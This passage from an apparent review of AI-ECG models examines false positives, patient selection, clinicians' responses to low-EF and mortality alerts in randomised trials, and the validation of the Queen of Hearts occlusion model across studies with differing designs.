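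In 5,198 people referred for their first echocardiogram, the method cut false positives by a median of 87.8% across heart conditions, compared with running the ECG model on everyone. In 33,518 participants of UK Biobank, a large volunteer study, the median cut was 61.7%.

A fall in false positives doesn't by itself show that selecting patients for screening works, since screening nobody would remove all of them. In an invented example, records are used to select 200 of 1,000 people, including 30 of the 50 with structural heart disease. EchoNext's false flags would fall from 236 to 42 and its PPV would rise from 13.5% to 34%, but it would find only 22 of the 50 patients, compared with 37 if everyone were screened. *TARGET-AI* does better than this example on the evidence so far. Sensitivity was maintained in UK Biobank, and in the hospital group the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity,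 rose by a median of 0.25.

Selection also changes how a physician should read the flag. A past heart attack is normally a reason to take a flag more seriously. But if the software has already used that heart attack to select the patient, the PPV for the selected group already reflects it, and a physician who factors it in again counts it twice.

Other researchers want to use negative results to avoid scans. *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* (2026) notes that over 40% of first outpatient echocardiograms show nothing significant, and describes a model for finding patients unlikely to have structural disease. A negative result must be much more reliable for this use than for screening. People already referred for a scan are a high-risk group, and in EchoNext's test sample 15.4% of those without a flag had the disease.

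### False positives who become ill later

Some patients with a low-EF flag and a normal echocardiogram develop a low EF later. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* reports that patients with false-positive results from the 2019 Mayo model had a fourfold higher risk of this. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* also found a raised risk with another model. Shaulian and colleagues note that some patients with false-positive results from an aortic stenosis model later developed that disease.

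The pattern extends to serious illness and death. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* followed 1,007 patients for two years. The model had flagged 339 of them for low ejection fraction (EF), and 255 of those flags were false. Among patients whose EF was at least 50%, 27.2% of those with a flag had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 11.9% of those without one. More of the flagged patients also died (20.4% compared with 9.6%).

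Part of the difference comes from things a physician could know without the model. The raw percentages differ by a factor of 2.3, but after adjustment for other patient characteristics, the flagged patients with a normal EF had 1.71 times the event rate of the others. Nearly three-quarters of these flagged patients had no major event in the two years.

A flag's value also depends on when EF is measured. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* studied patients with left bundle branch block, a fault that delays the electrical signal to the left ventricle. Low EF later appeared in 38% of the false positives and 8.5% of the true negatives. The paper describes this as a long-term risk, but the median follow-up was only 117 days. With such short follow-up, some of the "new" cases may have been patients whose first EF was just above the cutoff or was measured incorrectly.

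A false positive was much less predictive of later outcomes in a study of a different type of heart failure, in which EF stays normal. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, 0.5% of patients with false positives died of heart disease or went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 0.2% of those with true negatives. The figure was 2.5% among patients whose disease the model had missed, so the diagnosis predicted these outcomes far better than the flag did.

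These findings justify some trust in a low-EF flag as a sign of risk. They do not make it more likely that the patient's EF is low today. A physician who doubts a clearly normal echocardiogram because of the flag is relying on it too much. A repeat scan later may be reasonable, but the follow-up studies did not test whether repeat scans help patients.

Later diagnoses also make errors harder to define. If any later heart disease turns a false positive into an early detection, any false positive can be excused as disease that hasn't appeared yet. A fair count requires choosing the disease and the time limit in advance, and applying both to negative results too. At the rates in the bundle branch block study, a group with 100 false positives and 500 true negatives would have 38 false positives reclassified as early detections and about 43 true negatives reclassified as misses.

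### What a physician needs to know about a flag

To judge how much to rely on a flag, a physician needs a rough estimate of how likely the disease was before the test. A product cannot supply this without information about the patient, and the prevalence in the manufacturer's study is a poor substitute. The physician also needs the model's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, measured in similar patients. The physician can then use odds to quickly calculate the probability of disease after the test. If a breathless patient had a 20% chance of structural heart disease, an EchoNext flag raises it to about 43%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 8%.

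A flag's worth also depends on how the model defines the condition. EchoNext's label for a weak left ventricle means an EF of 45% or less, while the 2019 Mayo model used 35%, so flagging a patient with an EF of 40% would be correct for EchoNext but a false alarm for the Mayo model. A calibrated probability would also show whether the patient barely crossed the threshold for a flag or far exceeded it.

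The standard output of Viz HCM and EchoNext contains little information about what a flag is worth in a given patient group. Both give a yes-or-no notification, and EchoNext can also name specific diseases. The FDA requires the labelling for this type of device to include test results for different patient groups, known limitations and guidance on interpretation. A physician can therefore look up most of the missing numbers in the labelling, but not in the ECG report.

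## How physicians act on alerts for low ejection fraction and other hidden risks

An alert for low EF helps a patient only if someone orders an echocardiogram and treats any problem it shows. Three large randomised trials, two on low EF and one on the risk of death, have tested what physicians do when software warns them about something they can't see on the tracing. In each trial, the model also ran on the ECGs of a comparison group whose physicians never learned the result, so the trials also show how flagged patients fare without an alert.

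### The EAGLE trial

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the results of EAGLE, a trial in Mayo Clinic primary care. Researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams from 45 clinics or hospitals to receive results from a model that detects low ejection fraction (181 clinicians) or to continue usual care (177 clinicians). Because they randomised whole teams, no clinician had patients in both groups. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG during routine care.

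*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers developed the alert through four months of interviews and prototypes with clinicians from primary care, cardiology, emergency medicine and anaesthesiology. The finished report appeared in the patient's electronic record with a positive or negative result. If it was positive, the clinician also got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) notes that weekly reminders followed if the clinician took no action. Few hospitals would send such reminders outside a trial, so clinicians may respond less to an ordinary product.

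The model flagged 6% of patients. Within 90 days, clinicians had newly diagnosed low EF (here, 50% or less) in 2.1% of all patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the comparison group (p = 0.007). That is about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Among flagged patients, the rates were 19.5% and 14.5%.

The most direct measure of reliance is the share of flagged patients who had an echocardiogram. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share was 49.6% with an alert (343 of 692 patients) and 38.1% without (253 of 664). Clinicians would have scanned 38% of these patients anyway, so not every scan in the alert group was a response to the alert. The alert led to a scan for fewer than one in five of the other 62%.

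The extra scans prompted by the alert were worth doing. The alert raised the share of flagged patients who were scanned by 11.5 percentage points and the share diagnosed with low EF by 5.0 points, so about 43% of the extra scans found low EF. This figure is rough because both differences are uncertain. Scans that clinicians ordered without an alert found low EF about 38% of the time. If those clinicians had already been picking out the sickest of the flagged patients, the extra scans should have found low EF less often than that, so they probably had not been.

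Total echocardiogram use hardly changed. Clinicians scanned 19.2% of all patients in the alert group and 18.2% in the comparison group (p = 0.17). *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a meta-analysis by Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), suggests that AI-ECG may reduce the number of scans that find nothing. Thao and colleagues' counts do not support this for EAGLE. Clinicians scanned 17.3% of unflagged patients in the alert group and 17.0% in the comparison group. They scanned more of the flagged patients without scanning fewer of the rest, and the total barely rose because so few patients were flagged.

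Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of patients with a new diagnosis got at least one prescription. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that EAGLE was not designed to show whether patients ultimately benefited. Thao and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that benefit and calculated a cost of $27,858 for each additional year of healthy life, which they consider good value. The estimate depends on early treatment working as well for these patients as it did in earlier drug trials. The cost was only $1,651 in outpatients, where the alert also changed more decisions, raising the share of flagged patients scanned from 30.5% to 49.2%.

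### Which clinicians followed the alerts

Some EAGLE clinicians ordered far more scans after alerts than others. *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) divided 165 clinicians in the alert group into 41 "high adopters", who followed the recommendation most often, and 124 "low adopters". High adopters diagnosed low EF in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for low adopters.

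Much of this doubling follows from how the study defined its groups. Clinicians need a scan to diagnose low EF, and the study sorted them by how often they ordered one. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* presents the doubling as a sign of how helpful the tool is. (Mayo holds a patent on the technology.) Diagnoses per flagged patient can't show whether low adopters were choosing correctly which alerts to dismiss. The share of scans that found low EF would be a better test. If low adopters were choosing well, their scans should have found low EF more often than high adopters' scans did.

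The study also grouped clinicians using very few alerts, about four per clinician on average. If Rushlow's percentages refer to the same 692 flagged patients, the high adopters had only about 15% of them, or two or three each. A clinician with two flagged patients who both happened to be breathless could easily be classed as a high adopter. The study's odds ratio of 1.62 is also well below the 2.5 calculated from the raw percentages, presumably because it adjusts for other differences between the groups.

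High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, and more often worked in family medicine than in internal medicine. This resembles the pattern with rule-based programs, where less expert readers seemed to defer more. However, high adopters also tended to have less complex patients, which could explain their higher adoption even if they were no more deferential. A clinician whose patients have several serious illnesses has more good reasons to put off an echocardiogram. According to Mayo Clinic, clinicians' age and years of experience made no significant difference.

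### Why clinicians followed or ignored them

Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians from ten EAGLE teams. They chose the five teams that had ordered echocardiograms most often after an alert and the five that had ordered them least often. The interviewers did not know which group each team belonged to. All the clinicians could correctly explain what the tool did, and the two groups raised much the same points. Differing opinions of the software therefore don't seem to explain why some teams ordered more scans.

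Some clinicians were glad of the help. One said of a diagnosis, "I woulda missed it." Others quickly lost faith in the alerts. The clearest hint of underreliance in the interviews came from a clinician who had received alerts about patients with known heart disease and said, "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding." Known heart disease makes low EF more likely, so those alerts may well have been right. They were redundant only if a recent scan had already measured the patient's EF, and even that would not justify disregarding alerts about other patients.

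Another clinician, whose flagged patient had end-stage liver failure, first called the alert invalid and then wondered whether it might be correct. Even a correct alert might not have been worth acting on, if knowing the patient's EF would not have changed the treatment. Other clinicians described patients whose cancer treatment had to come first. Deciding against the scan in these situations is not underreliance, because a clinician can do so while believing the alert.

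Many of the obstacles had little to do with medicine. The alerts arrived by email, outside the patient's record and usually not during a visit. One clinician said ordering the scan would have been simple with the patient in the room, but otherwise it meant an extra half-hour phone call. The alerts went to the primary care clinician even when an emergency department had ordered the ECG, and some recipients did not know whether they were supposed to act. The reminders irritated recipients and made it harder to tell which alerts they had already dealt with. A clinician who ignores an alert for such reasons may not have judged whether it is right.

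Clinicians also had to explain the result to patients. One disliked the idea of phoning someone out of the blue to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so", but clinicians had little other reason to give before the scan. They worried about the scan too, because it would often turn out normal and, by one clinician's estimate, cost several thousand dollars.

*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or almost daily. All worked with rule-based software, but none had used an AI-ECG model in practice, so their views on these models are expectations rather than accounts of use. These physicians worried about overreliance, whereas the EAGLE clinicians, who had used such a model, talked more about why they had disregarded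 alerts.

One Stockholm physician wanted more solid evidence of atrial fibrillation than an AI result alone, but thought the result might be enough for some other findings, as it is with a blood test for inflammation. Another compared AI-ECG with troponin, a blood test for heart muscle damage, and doubted that full transparency was necessary. These physicians may be more willing to accept an unexplained result when they cannot read the answer from the ECG themselves. Several said they would trust AI-ECG only if it had been properly validated.

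### Low-EF alerts on hospital wards

A later trial found a similar gain in diagnoses, but the gain came about differently. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested another low-EF model at a teaching hospital in Taipei. The 13,631 patients were on wards under the care of non-cardiologists. Each patient's medical record number determined whether the physician would receive real-time on-screen alerts.

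The model flagged 9.2% of patients in the alert group and 8.6% in the comparison group. Within 30 days, physicians had newly diagnosed an EF of 50% or less in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the comparison group (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). Among flagged patients, they had newly diagnosed it in 13.0% of the alert group and 8.9% of the comparison group. Yet physicians ordered echocardiograms for similar shares of all patients, 17.1% in the alert group and 17.3% in the comparison group. The table compares flagged patients in the two trials. The EAGLE figures in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

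| Flagged patients | Number | Had an echocardiogram | Scans that found an EF of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, without alert | 664 | 38.1% | about 38% |
| EAGLE, with alert | 692 | 49.6% | about 39% |
| Taipei, without alert | 583 | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| Taipei, with alert | 629 | 36.7% | 34.2% |

In EAGLE, clinicians found more disease by scanning more people. In Taipei, they scanned a slightly smaller share of flagged patients and found much more disease. All flagged patients had the same "high risk" status, so physicians couldn't have used the alert to choose which of them to scan. If the result isn't due to chance, the physicians must have gathered other evidence.

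Tsai and colleagues also examined referrals. Physicians referred 29.3% of flagged patients to a cardiologist in the alert group and 23.5% in the comparison group. After adjusting for group size, the alert group had about 25 more diagnoses among flagged patients, about 18 of them in patients whom a cardiologist had seen. Consulting a specialist is a sensible response to a flag that nobody can check on the tracing. But among patients who did not see a cardiologist, the share of scans that led to a diagnosis was also higher in the alert group, at 32% compared with 18%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alert led physicians to assess patients more carefully and order scans more selectively. They decided to analyze referrals only after noticing the pattern of scans, so this explanation is a hypothesis for another trial to test.

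The main result should also be read with some caution. The researchers originally registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several hospitals, with an EF of 35% or less within 90 days as the primary outcome. They say they changed the plan early on, but they did not update the public registry until October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended. With a p-value of 0.023, the evidence is not strong enough to dismiss this concern. However, the trial may have understated the effect, because the same physicians could treat patients in both groups, and alerts about some patients may have made them think of low EF in others.

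Ahmed and colleagues pooled these two trials with a smaller one from Nigeria and found 36% more new diagnoses with AI-ECG, or one more for every 204 patients screened. They rate the certainty of this result as high in the text but low in a table. The low rating is easier to defend, because clinicians knew which group they were in and the trials used different follow-up periods. They also give the model's PPV in EAGLE as about 19.5%, but that is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, including the half who never had a scan. Among flagged patients who had a scan, the PPV was about 39%.

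### An alert for the risk of death

A physician can use an echocardiogram to check a low-EF alert, but no test can confirm that a patient is at high risk of dying. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an alert for high risk of death in a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. The system warned the physician if the patient's ECG score was higher than those of 95% of people in earlier research. About one in ten emergency and ward patients scored that high. The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events* quotes the message, which told physicians to "intensively attend to the patient’s conditions" without identifying a possible problem.

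Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower with the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, included no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

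It is less clear what the physicians did differently. High-risk patients received more intensive care in the alert group than in the comparison group, but Lin and colleagues write that they do not yet know exactly how the alert reduced deaths. The largest effect was on deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients, which occurred in 0.2% of those in the alert group and 2.4% of those in the comparison group. If a tenth of patients were at high risk, that is roughly two deaths compared with 19. The confidence interval for this hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56. Such a large effect would be surprising from so general a warning. Several of the researchers may also profit from the model's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

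Physicians had some means of judging these alerts, because the model's score tended to rise with heart rate and with a standard early-warning score used on wards, so some flagged patients would have looked ill at the bedside. The cause was harder to guess, because a high score in the comparison group predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart attacks. A physician who looked only for heart disease could have missed the illness that put the patient at risk.

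It is almost impossible to tell whether a physician relied too much or too little on this alert for an individual patient. If a flagged patient receives closer care and survives, the care may have worked or the alert may have been a false alarm. Only a comparison between groups can show whether acting on such alerts helps. In this trial, acting on them helped, though the confidence interval for the main result barely excludes no effect.

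### When ignoring an alert is a mistake

In EAGLE, 349 flagged patients in the alert group had no echocardiogram within 90 days, so nobody knows how many of them had a low EF. For their simulation, Thao and colleagues redefined low EF as 40% or less and used the PPV from earlier validation studies, assuming that 33.8% of these patients had it. That figure is probably too high. Only about 22% of the flagged patients whom clinicians did scan had an EF that low, and clinicians presumably left out some of the less worrying cases.

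Even a much lower figure would mean that clinicians ignored too many alerts. If 10% of the 349 unscanned patients had an EF of 40% or less, that would be about 35 people. A 10% chance is twice the threshold for ordering an echocardiogram in the earlier example of weighing missed cases against unneeded scans. By that standard, most of these patients should have had one, except those whose other illnesses made the result irrelevant. The high yield of the extra scans in EAGLE also suggests that many useful scans remained to be done. Overall, the trial suggests that clinicians relied too little on the alerts, though it can't show which individual decisions were wrong.

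There is less sign of overreliance, such as clinicians skipping a necessary scan because the model did not flag the patient. In EAGLE, clinicians scanned unflagged patients about as often in both groups, and the same was true in Taipei (14.5% with the system and 14.4% without). But clinicians may not have seen the negative results, since EAGLE sent emails only for positive ones, and Barry and colleagues found that clinicians rarely opened the report in the record. A product that printed "low EF not suspected" on every negative ECG might well reassure more people than it should.

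All of these judgements require a comparison group. Physics World reports that when EchoNext's developers ran it on past ECGs, 55% of the patients it marked as high-risk had gone on to have a first echocardiogram, and almost three-quarters of those scans found disease. That scanning rate is higher than the EAGLE alert achieved, but the figures come from a retrospective analysis of ECG data and don't measure how physicians respond to an alert.

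Researchers can use comparison groups to measure how many decisions an alert changes, but not whether the physicians who ignored it chose the right patients. That would require scanning the patients whom physicians had decided not to scan. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarises the Nigerian trial of 1,232 pregnant or recently pregnant women, in which screening with an AI-enabled stethoscope and ECG found a weak left ventricle in 4.1%, compared with 2.0% under usual care. Everyone in the screened group had an echocardiogram, but the protocol required it, so there were no decisions by clinicians to compare with the results.

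A trial could combine the two designs by having clinicians record whether they would order a scan for each flagged patient, and why, and then scanning all of them. If low EF were as common among the patients clinicians would not have scanned as among those they would have, their judgement would have added nothing to the flag. If it were much rarer, many decisions to ignore an alert would count as sound. The reasons would distinguish clinicians who doubted the model from those who believed it but had a sicker patient to attend to. EAGLE's reminders stopped only when clinicians ordered the scan or explained why not, so some of this information may already exist. Yet Naye and colleagues, whose review included EAGLE, found no study of AI in primary care that reported how often clinicians agreed with the software, overrode it or relied on it.

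Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* describes a randomised trial of a low-EF model in outpatient care. The outcome is diagnosis of an EF of 40% or less. BiotechHunter's entry of the same name lists the trial as terminated, with 11,610 participants, but Ahmed and colleagues, who updated their search in September 2026, call it ongoing and found no results. Clinicians in this trial open the model's result through a link in the patient's record. If the system logs those clicks, the researchers could at least separate clinicians who saw a flag and decided against a scan from those who never looked.

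## Detecting a blocked coronary artery without classic ST elevation

Clinicians have far less time to check a suspected coronary artery blockage than a low-EF flag. Paramedics and emergency physicians must decide quickly, mainly from the ECG, whether to activate the catheterization laboratory, which means calling in a team to image the coronary arteries and reopen a blocked one. The main sign they look for, ST elevation, is often absent when an artery is blocked and sometimes present when none is.

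### Why ST elevation is an unreliable sign

*Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 23,704 patients in which ST elevation had a sensitivity of 43.6% and a specificity of 96.5% for an acute blockage. Clinicians classify heart attacks that don't meet the ST-elevation criteria as NSTEMI (non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction), and these patients usually wait longer for treatment. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that 25–30% of them have a blocked artery and that the delay is associated with a doubling of mortality.

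Some blockages are missed because of their location. The standard chest electrodes sit on the front and left side of the chest, away from the back wall of the heart, so a blockage affecting that wall raises the ST segment as seen from behind but lowers it on the printed tracing. The elevation may also come and go between recordings, because the T wave may swell before the ST segment rises and a clot can dissolve and re-form. In other cases, the change may be too small to meet the criteria. Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues explain in *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2023) that currents from injured muscle combine before they reach the skin, which can weaken the ST change there. Where the criteria require a rise of 1 millimetre, 0.8 millimetres counts as negative, even if the patient's whole QRS complex is tiny.

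Thickened heart muscle, inflammation around the heart, a recent cardiac arrest and a harmless variant in healthy people can also raise the ST segment and cause false alarms. Herman's team cites earlier studies in which 15–25% of activations for suspected STEMI found no blockage that explained the ECG. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at up to 40% when paramedics or emergency physicians make the decision.

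### What trained readers look for

Some physicians have learned to recognise an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) without the ST criteria. Mashiah and colleagues describe several of the patterns they use. In a blockage affecting the back wall of the heart, the ST segment is flat and depressed, most deeply in leads V1 to V4 across the front of the chest. The physician can check with electrodes on the patient's back, where half a millimetre of ST elevation is enough. "Hyperacute" T waves are broad, symmetrical and too bulky for the QRS complex before them, though high potassium can produce similar T waves. In the de Winter pattern, the ST segment starts one to three millimetres below the baseline and slopes up into a tall, symmetrical T wave, usually because the artery supplying the front of the heart has closed.

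In one study that Mashiah and colleagues summarise, experts looking for signs of a blocked artery beyond classic ST elevation found 86% of occlusions, compared with 41% for the STEMI criteria. Their specificity was slightly lower, at 91% compared with 94%. A third of the patients had an occlusion, far more than in an ordinary emergency department.

Engineers can write part of this knowledge into rules. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, tested such rules on 24,511 patients with chest pain in Swedish emergency departments. Their extended criteria also inverted several leads, so that ST depression at the front of the heart counted as elevation at the back, and added special rules for thickened hearts, pacemakers and left bundle branch block. Sensitivity rose from 23% with the ordinary STEMI criteria to 41%, but specificity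 fell from 98% to 95%, and only 14% of the extended criteria's positive results were correct. The rules left out hyperacute T waves, so better rules may be possible, but it is hard to define a "too bulky" T wave with a few thresholds.

### Building the Queen of Hearts model

Much of the evidence on neural networks for this task concerns Queen of Hearts, a model made by the Slovak company Powerful Medical. Herman and colleagues trained it on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with a suspected heart attack or threatened heart attack. Most came from a hospital in Aalst, Belgium, and the rest from an international collection of ECG images that the company's software converted back into signals. The network uses only 2.5 seconds from each lead, the length shown in a common paper format. It processes the leads separately, then combines them, using about 210,000 adjustable weights.

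The labels combined test results with expert opinion. Herman and colleagues defined OMI as a heart attack, confirmed by symptoms and blood troponin, with a narrowed "culprit" artery on the angiogram. That artery also had to have little or no flow, or need urgent reopening despite better flow. Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, two emergency physicians known for recognizing subtle occlusions, also judged ECGs in the training data.

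The team then tested the model on 2,222 other patients from Aalst and two US hospitals. It had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 93.7%, compared with 32.5% and 97.7% for the STEMI criteria. The model was more sensitive partly because its threshold allowed more false alarms. At a stricter threshold that matched the STEMI criteria's specificity, it still detected 65.8% of occlusions, about twice as many as the criteria did.

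The human experts were again Smith and Meyers, who read the test ECGs without clinical information and found 73.0% of occlusions with a specificity of 95.7%. Because angiograms were used to determine which patients had occlusions, the model could not score well just by agreeing with the two experts. But the performance of two leading specialists is a poor guide to how an ordinary physician would do. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* compares the model with five emergency medicine specialists on 36 ECGs, 24 of them from patients with OMI. The specialists' majority vote identified 16 of the 24 with one false alarm, while the model identified 23 with four false alarms. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that many physicians could not confirm a correct alert from the ECG.

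### When someone had already called the team

Several validation studies include only patients for whom someone had activated the catheterization laboratory. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* summarises one that covered 1,032 activations at three US centres between 2020 and 2024. In 601 cases, an angiogram and blood tests confirmed a heart attack with a culprit artery. The AI model Queen of Hearts had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 81% on the first ECG, compared with 71% and 29% for standard triage.

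The study's design largely explains the low specificity of standard triage. Patients without a heart attack were included only if a clinician had eventually called the team by mistake. The study left out the many patients whom clinicians had correctly sent down a slower path. It also left out patients whose blockage everyone had missed, so 71% can't be the true sensitivity of standard triage either. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about their own study and warn against comparing the model's sensitivity with that of routine care.

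ACC's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) also reports a "fivefold reduction" in false positives, from 41.8% to 7.9%. Both figures appear to be shares of all 1,032 patients. However, the 41.8% counts all 431 false activations, whenever the decision was made, while the 7.9% counts only the model's roughly 82 false flags on the first ECG. With a specificity of 29%, standard triage would have wrongly flagged about 306 patients (30%) on the first ECG. The reduction on the first ECG is therefore closer to fourfold.

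If the hospitals had called the team only for patients with a positive model result, they would have avoided about 349 false activations, but they would also have made no emergency call for 48 patients with a confirmed heart attack.

Cooper and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off between avoiding false alarms and missing occlusions at a Houston hospital that receives many complicated cases. Of 304 activations, 118 were false alarms. The model correctly classified 86 of these as negative but missed 20 of the 186 true occlusions. It recognised 15 of 17 false alarms in patients with thickened heart muscle, but only 9 of 16 in patients who had had a cardiac arrest.

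Sharkey, Herman and colleagues' *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2026) covers 2,523 activations in the US Midwest. The model flagged 93.8% of patients who had a culprit artery. Its specificity of 79.7% is based on just 133 patients who had neither a culprit artery nor raised troponin. That figure excludes another 314 who had raised troponin but no culprit artery, and the model flagged 61.5% of them. Many had conditions that imitate a blocked artery, such as takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart often brought on by stress. If every activation without a culprit artery counts as a false alarm, specificity falls to 51%. Some of those patients may have needed an urgent angiogram anyway, because no ECG reader can reliably tell these conditions from a blockage.

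The model missed 128 patients with a culprit artery, and a cardiologist also reread their ECGs. Of these, 81 showed a pattern that justified calling the team, and in 57 of the 81 the pattern was ordinary ST elevation. A physician reading the ECGs could therefore have caught most of these misses, much as physicians catch the errors of rule-based programs.

### When patients arrive with chest pain

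An emergency department would run the model on everyone with chest pain, most of whom have no blockage. Powerful Medical's *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted, ECG-Based Triage of Patients With Chest Pain* (2026) summarises a German study with 4,085 usable ECGs from consecutive patients with chest pain. Queen of Hearts found 73 of 104 acute blockages, and the STEMI criteria found 30. Among the 2,999 patients in whom repeated troponin tests had ruled out a heart attack, the model raised about 20 false alarms, compared with 150 for the STEMI criteria.

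The model found a smaller share of occlusions in the Swedish study, 243 of 467 (52%), but this was still more than twice the 23% for the STEMI criteria. Its PPV was 51%, compared with 17% for the criteria. On the same ECGs, the rule-based Glasgow program had a sensitivity of 32% and a PPV of 26%. The program was not designed specifically to find OMI, and no physician checked its statements, so these figures don't show how well physicians using it would have done.

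Of the model's 237 false positives in Sweden, 133 were patients who had no occlusion but were seriously ill with another kind of heart attack. With the threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.05, the model would have found 57 more occlusions but produced 581 more false positives, and it would still have missed 167 occlusions.

Both of those studies used stored ECGs. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*, Nani, Donazzan and colleagues (2026) instead enrolled patients prospectively in Bolzano, Italy. They ran an unnamed commercial smartphone algorithm on the first ECGs of 1,490 patients with suspected acute coronary disease but no ST elevation. It flagged 108 patients, 91 of them correctly, and missed 27 cases, for a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 99%.

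Of the patients the algorithm flagged, 84% had an occlusion, compared with 42% of the 283 whom physicians sent for angiography under the usual guidelines. These figures are positive predictive values, but in a press release the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) described them as the percentages of cases that the algorithm and human ECG readers correctly identified. The physicians had troponin results as well as the ECG, and many patients sent for angiography under the guidelines have no blockage, so the figures don't show that the algorithm reads ECGs twice as well as people. They do suggest that it can pick out most occlusions before the troponin results arrive.

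Queen of Hearts had its weakest result against other readers in Porto. In *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction*, Alves, Viana and colleagues (2026) ran the model on the ECGs of 812 patients admitted with a heart attack, 679 of whom had OMI. It found 58.9% of the occlusions, hardly more than the STEMI criteria (54.2%) and about the same as experienced cardiologists (59.8%). The cardiologists also had fewer false positives than the model. At these rates, about seven in ten patients with a negative result from the model had an occlusion.

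### Why the results differ so much

The last column shows whether any author has a known tie to Powerful Medical.

| Study | Patients | Share with occlusion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Company tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | 2,222 with suspected acute coronary disease | 21.6% | 80.6% | 93.7% | Yes |
| ACC (US registry) | 1,032 activations | 58% | 92% | 81% | Yes |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2,523 activations | 82% | 93.8% | 79.7%, or 51% with all patients without a culprit artery | Yes |
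| Cooper and colleagues | 304 activations | 61% | 89.2% | 72.9% | None listed |
| Powerful Medical (German study) | 4,085 with chest pain | 2.5% | 70% | 99.3% in patients ruled out by troponin | None listed |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24,511 with chest pain | 1.9% | 52% | 99% | Yes |
| Nani and colleagues (product unnamed) | 1,490 without ST elevation | 7.9% | 77% | 99% | None listed |
| Alves and colleagues | 812 with a confirmed heart attack | 83.6% | 58.9% | 85.7% | None listed |

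Patient selection explains part of the pattern. In the 2023 tests, Queen of Hearts had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 68.7% on ECGs that met the STEMI criteria, compared with 67.6% and 94.2% on the rest. Studies of activations include many patients with obvious ST elevation, which helps explain their high sensitivity and low specificity. In southern Sweden, ambulances take patients with a clear STEMI straight to the catheterization laboratory or coronary unit, so the emergency department sees the harder cases.

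These two sensitivities also give a rough prediction of the model's overall sensitivity at each hospital, based on the share of occlusions there that met the STEMI criteria. The prediction is close for Houston (85% predicted, 89% observed) and the German study (75% predicted, 70% observed), but far too high for Sweden (74% predicted, 52% observed) and Porto (82% predicted, 59% observed). Something besides the mix of obvious and subtle ECGs must have lowered sensitivity in Sweden and Porto.

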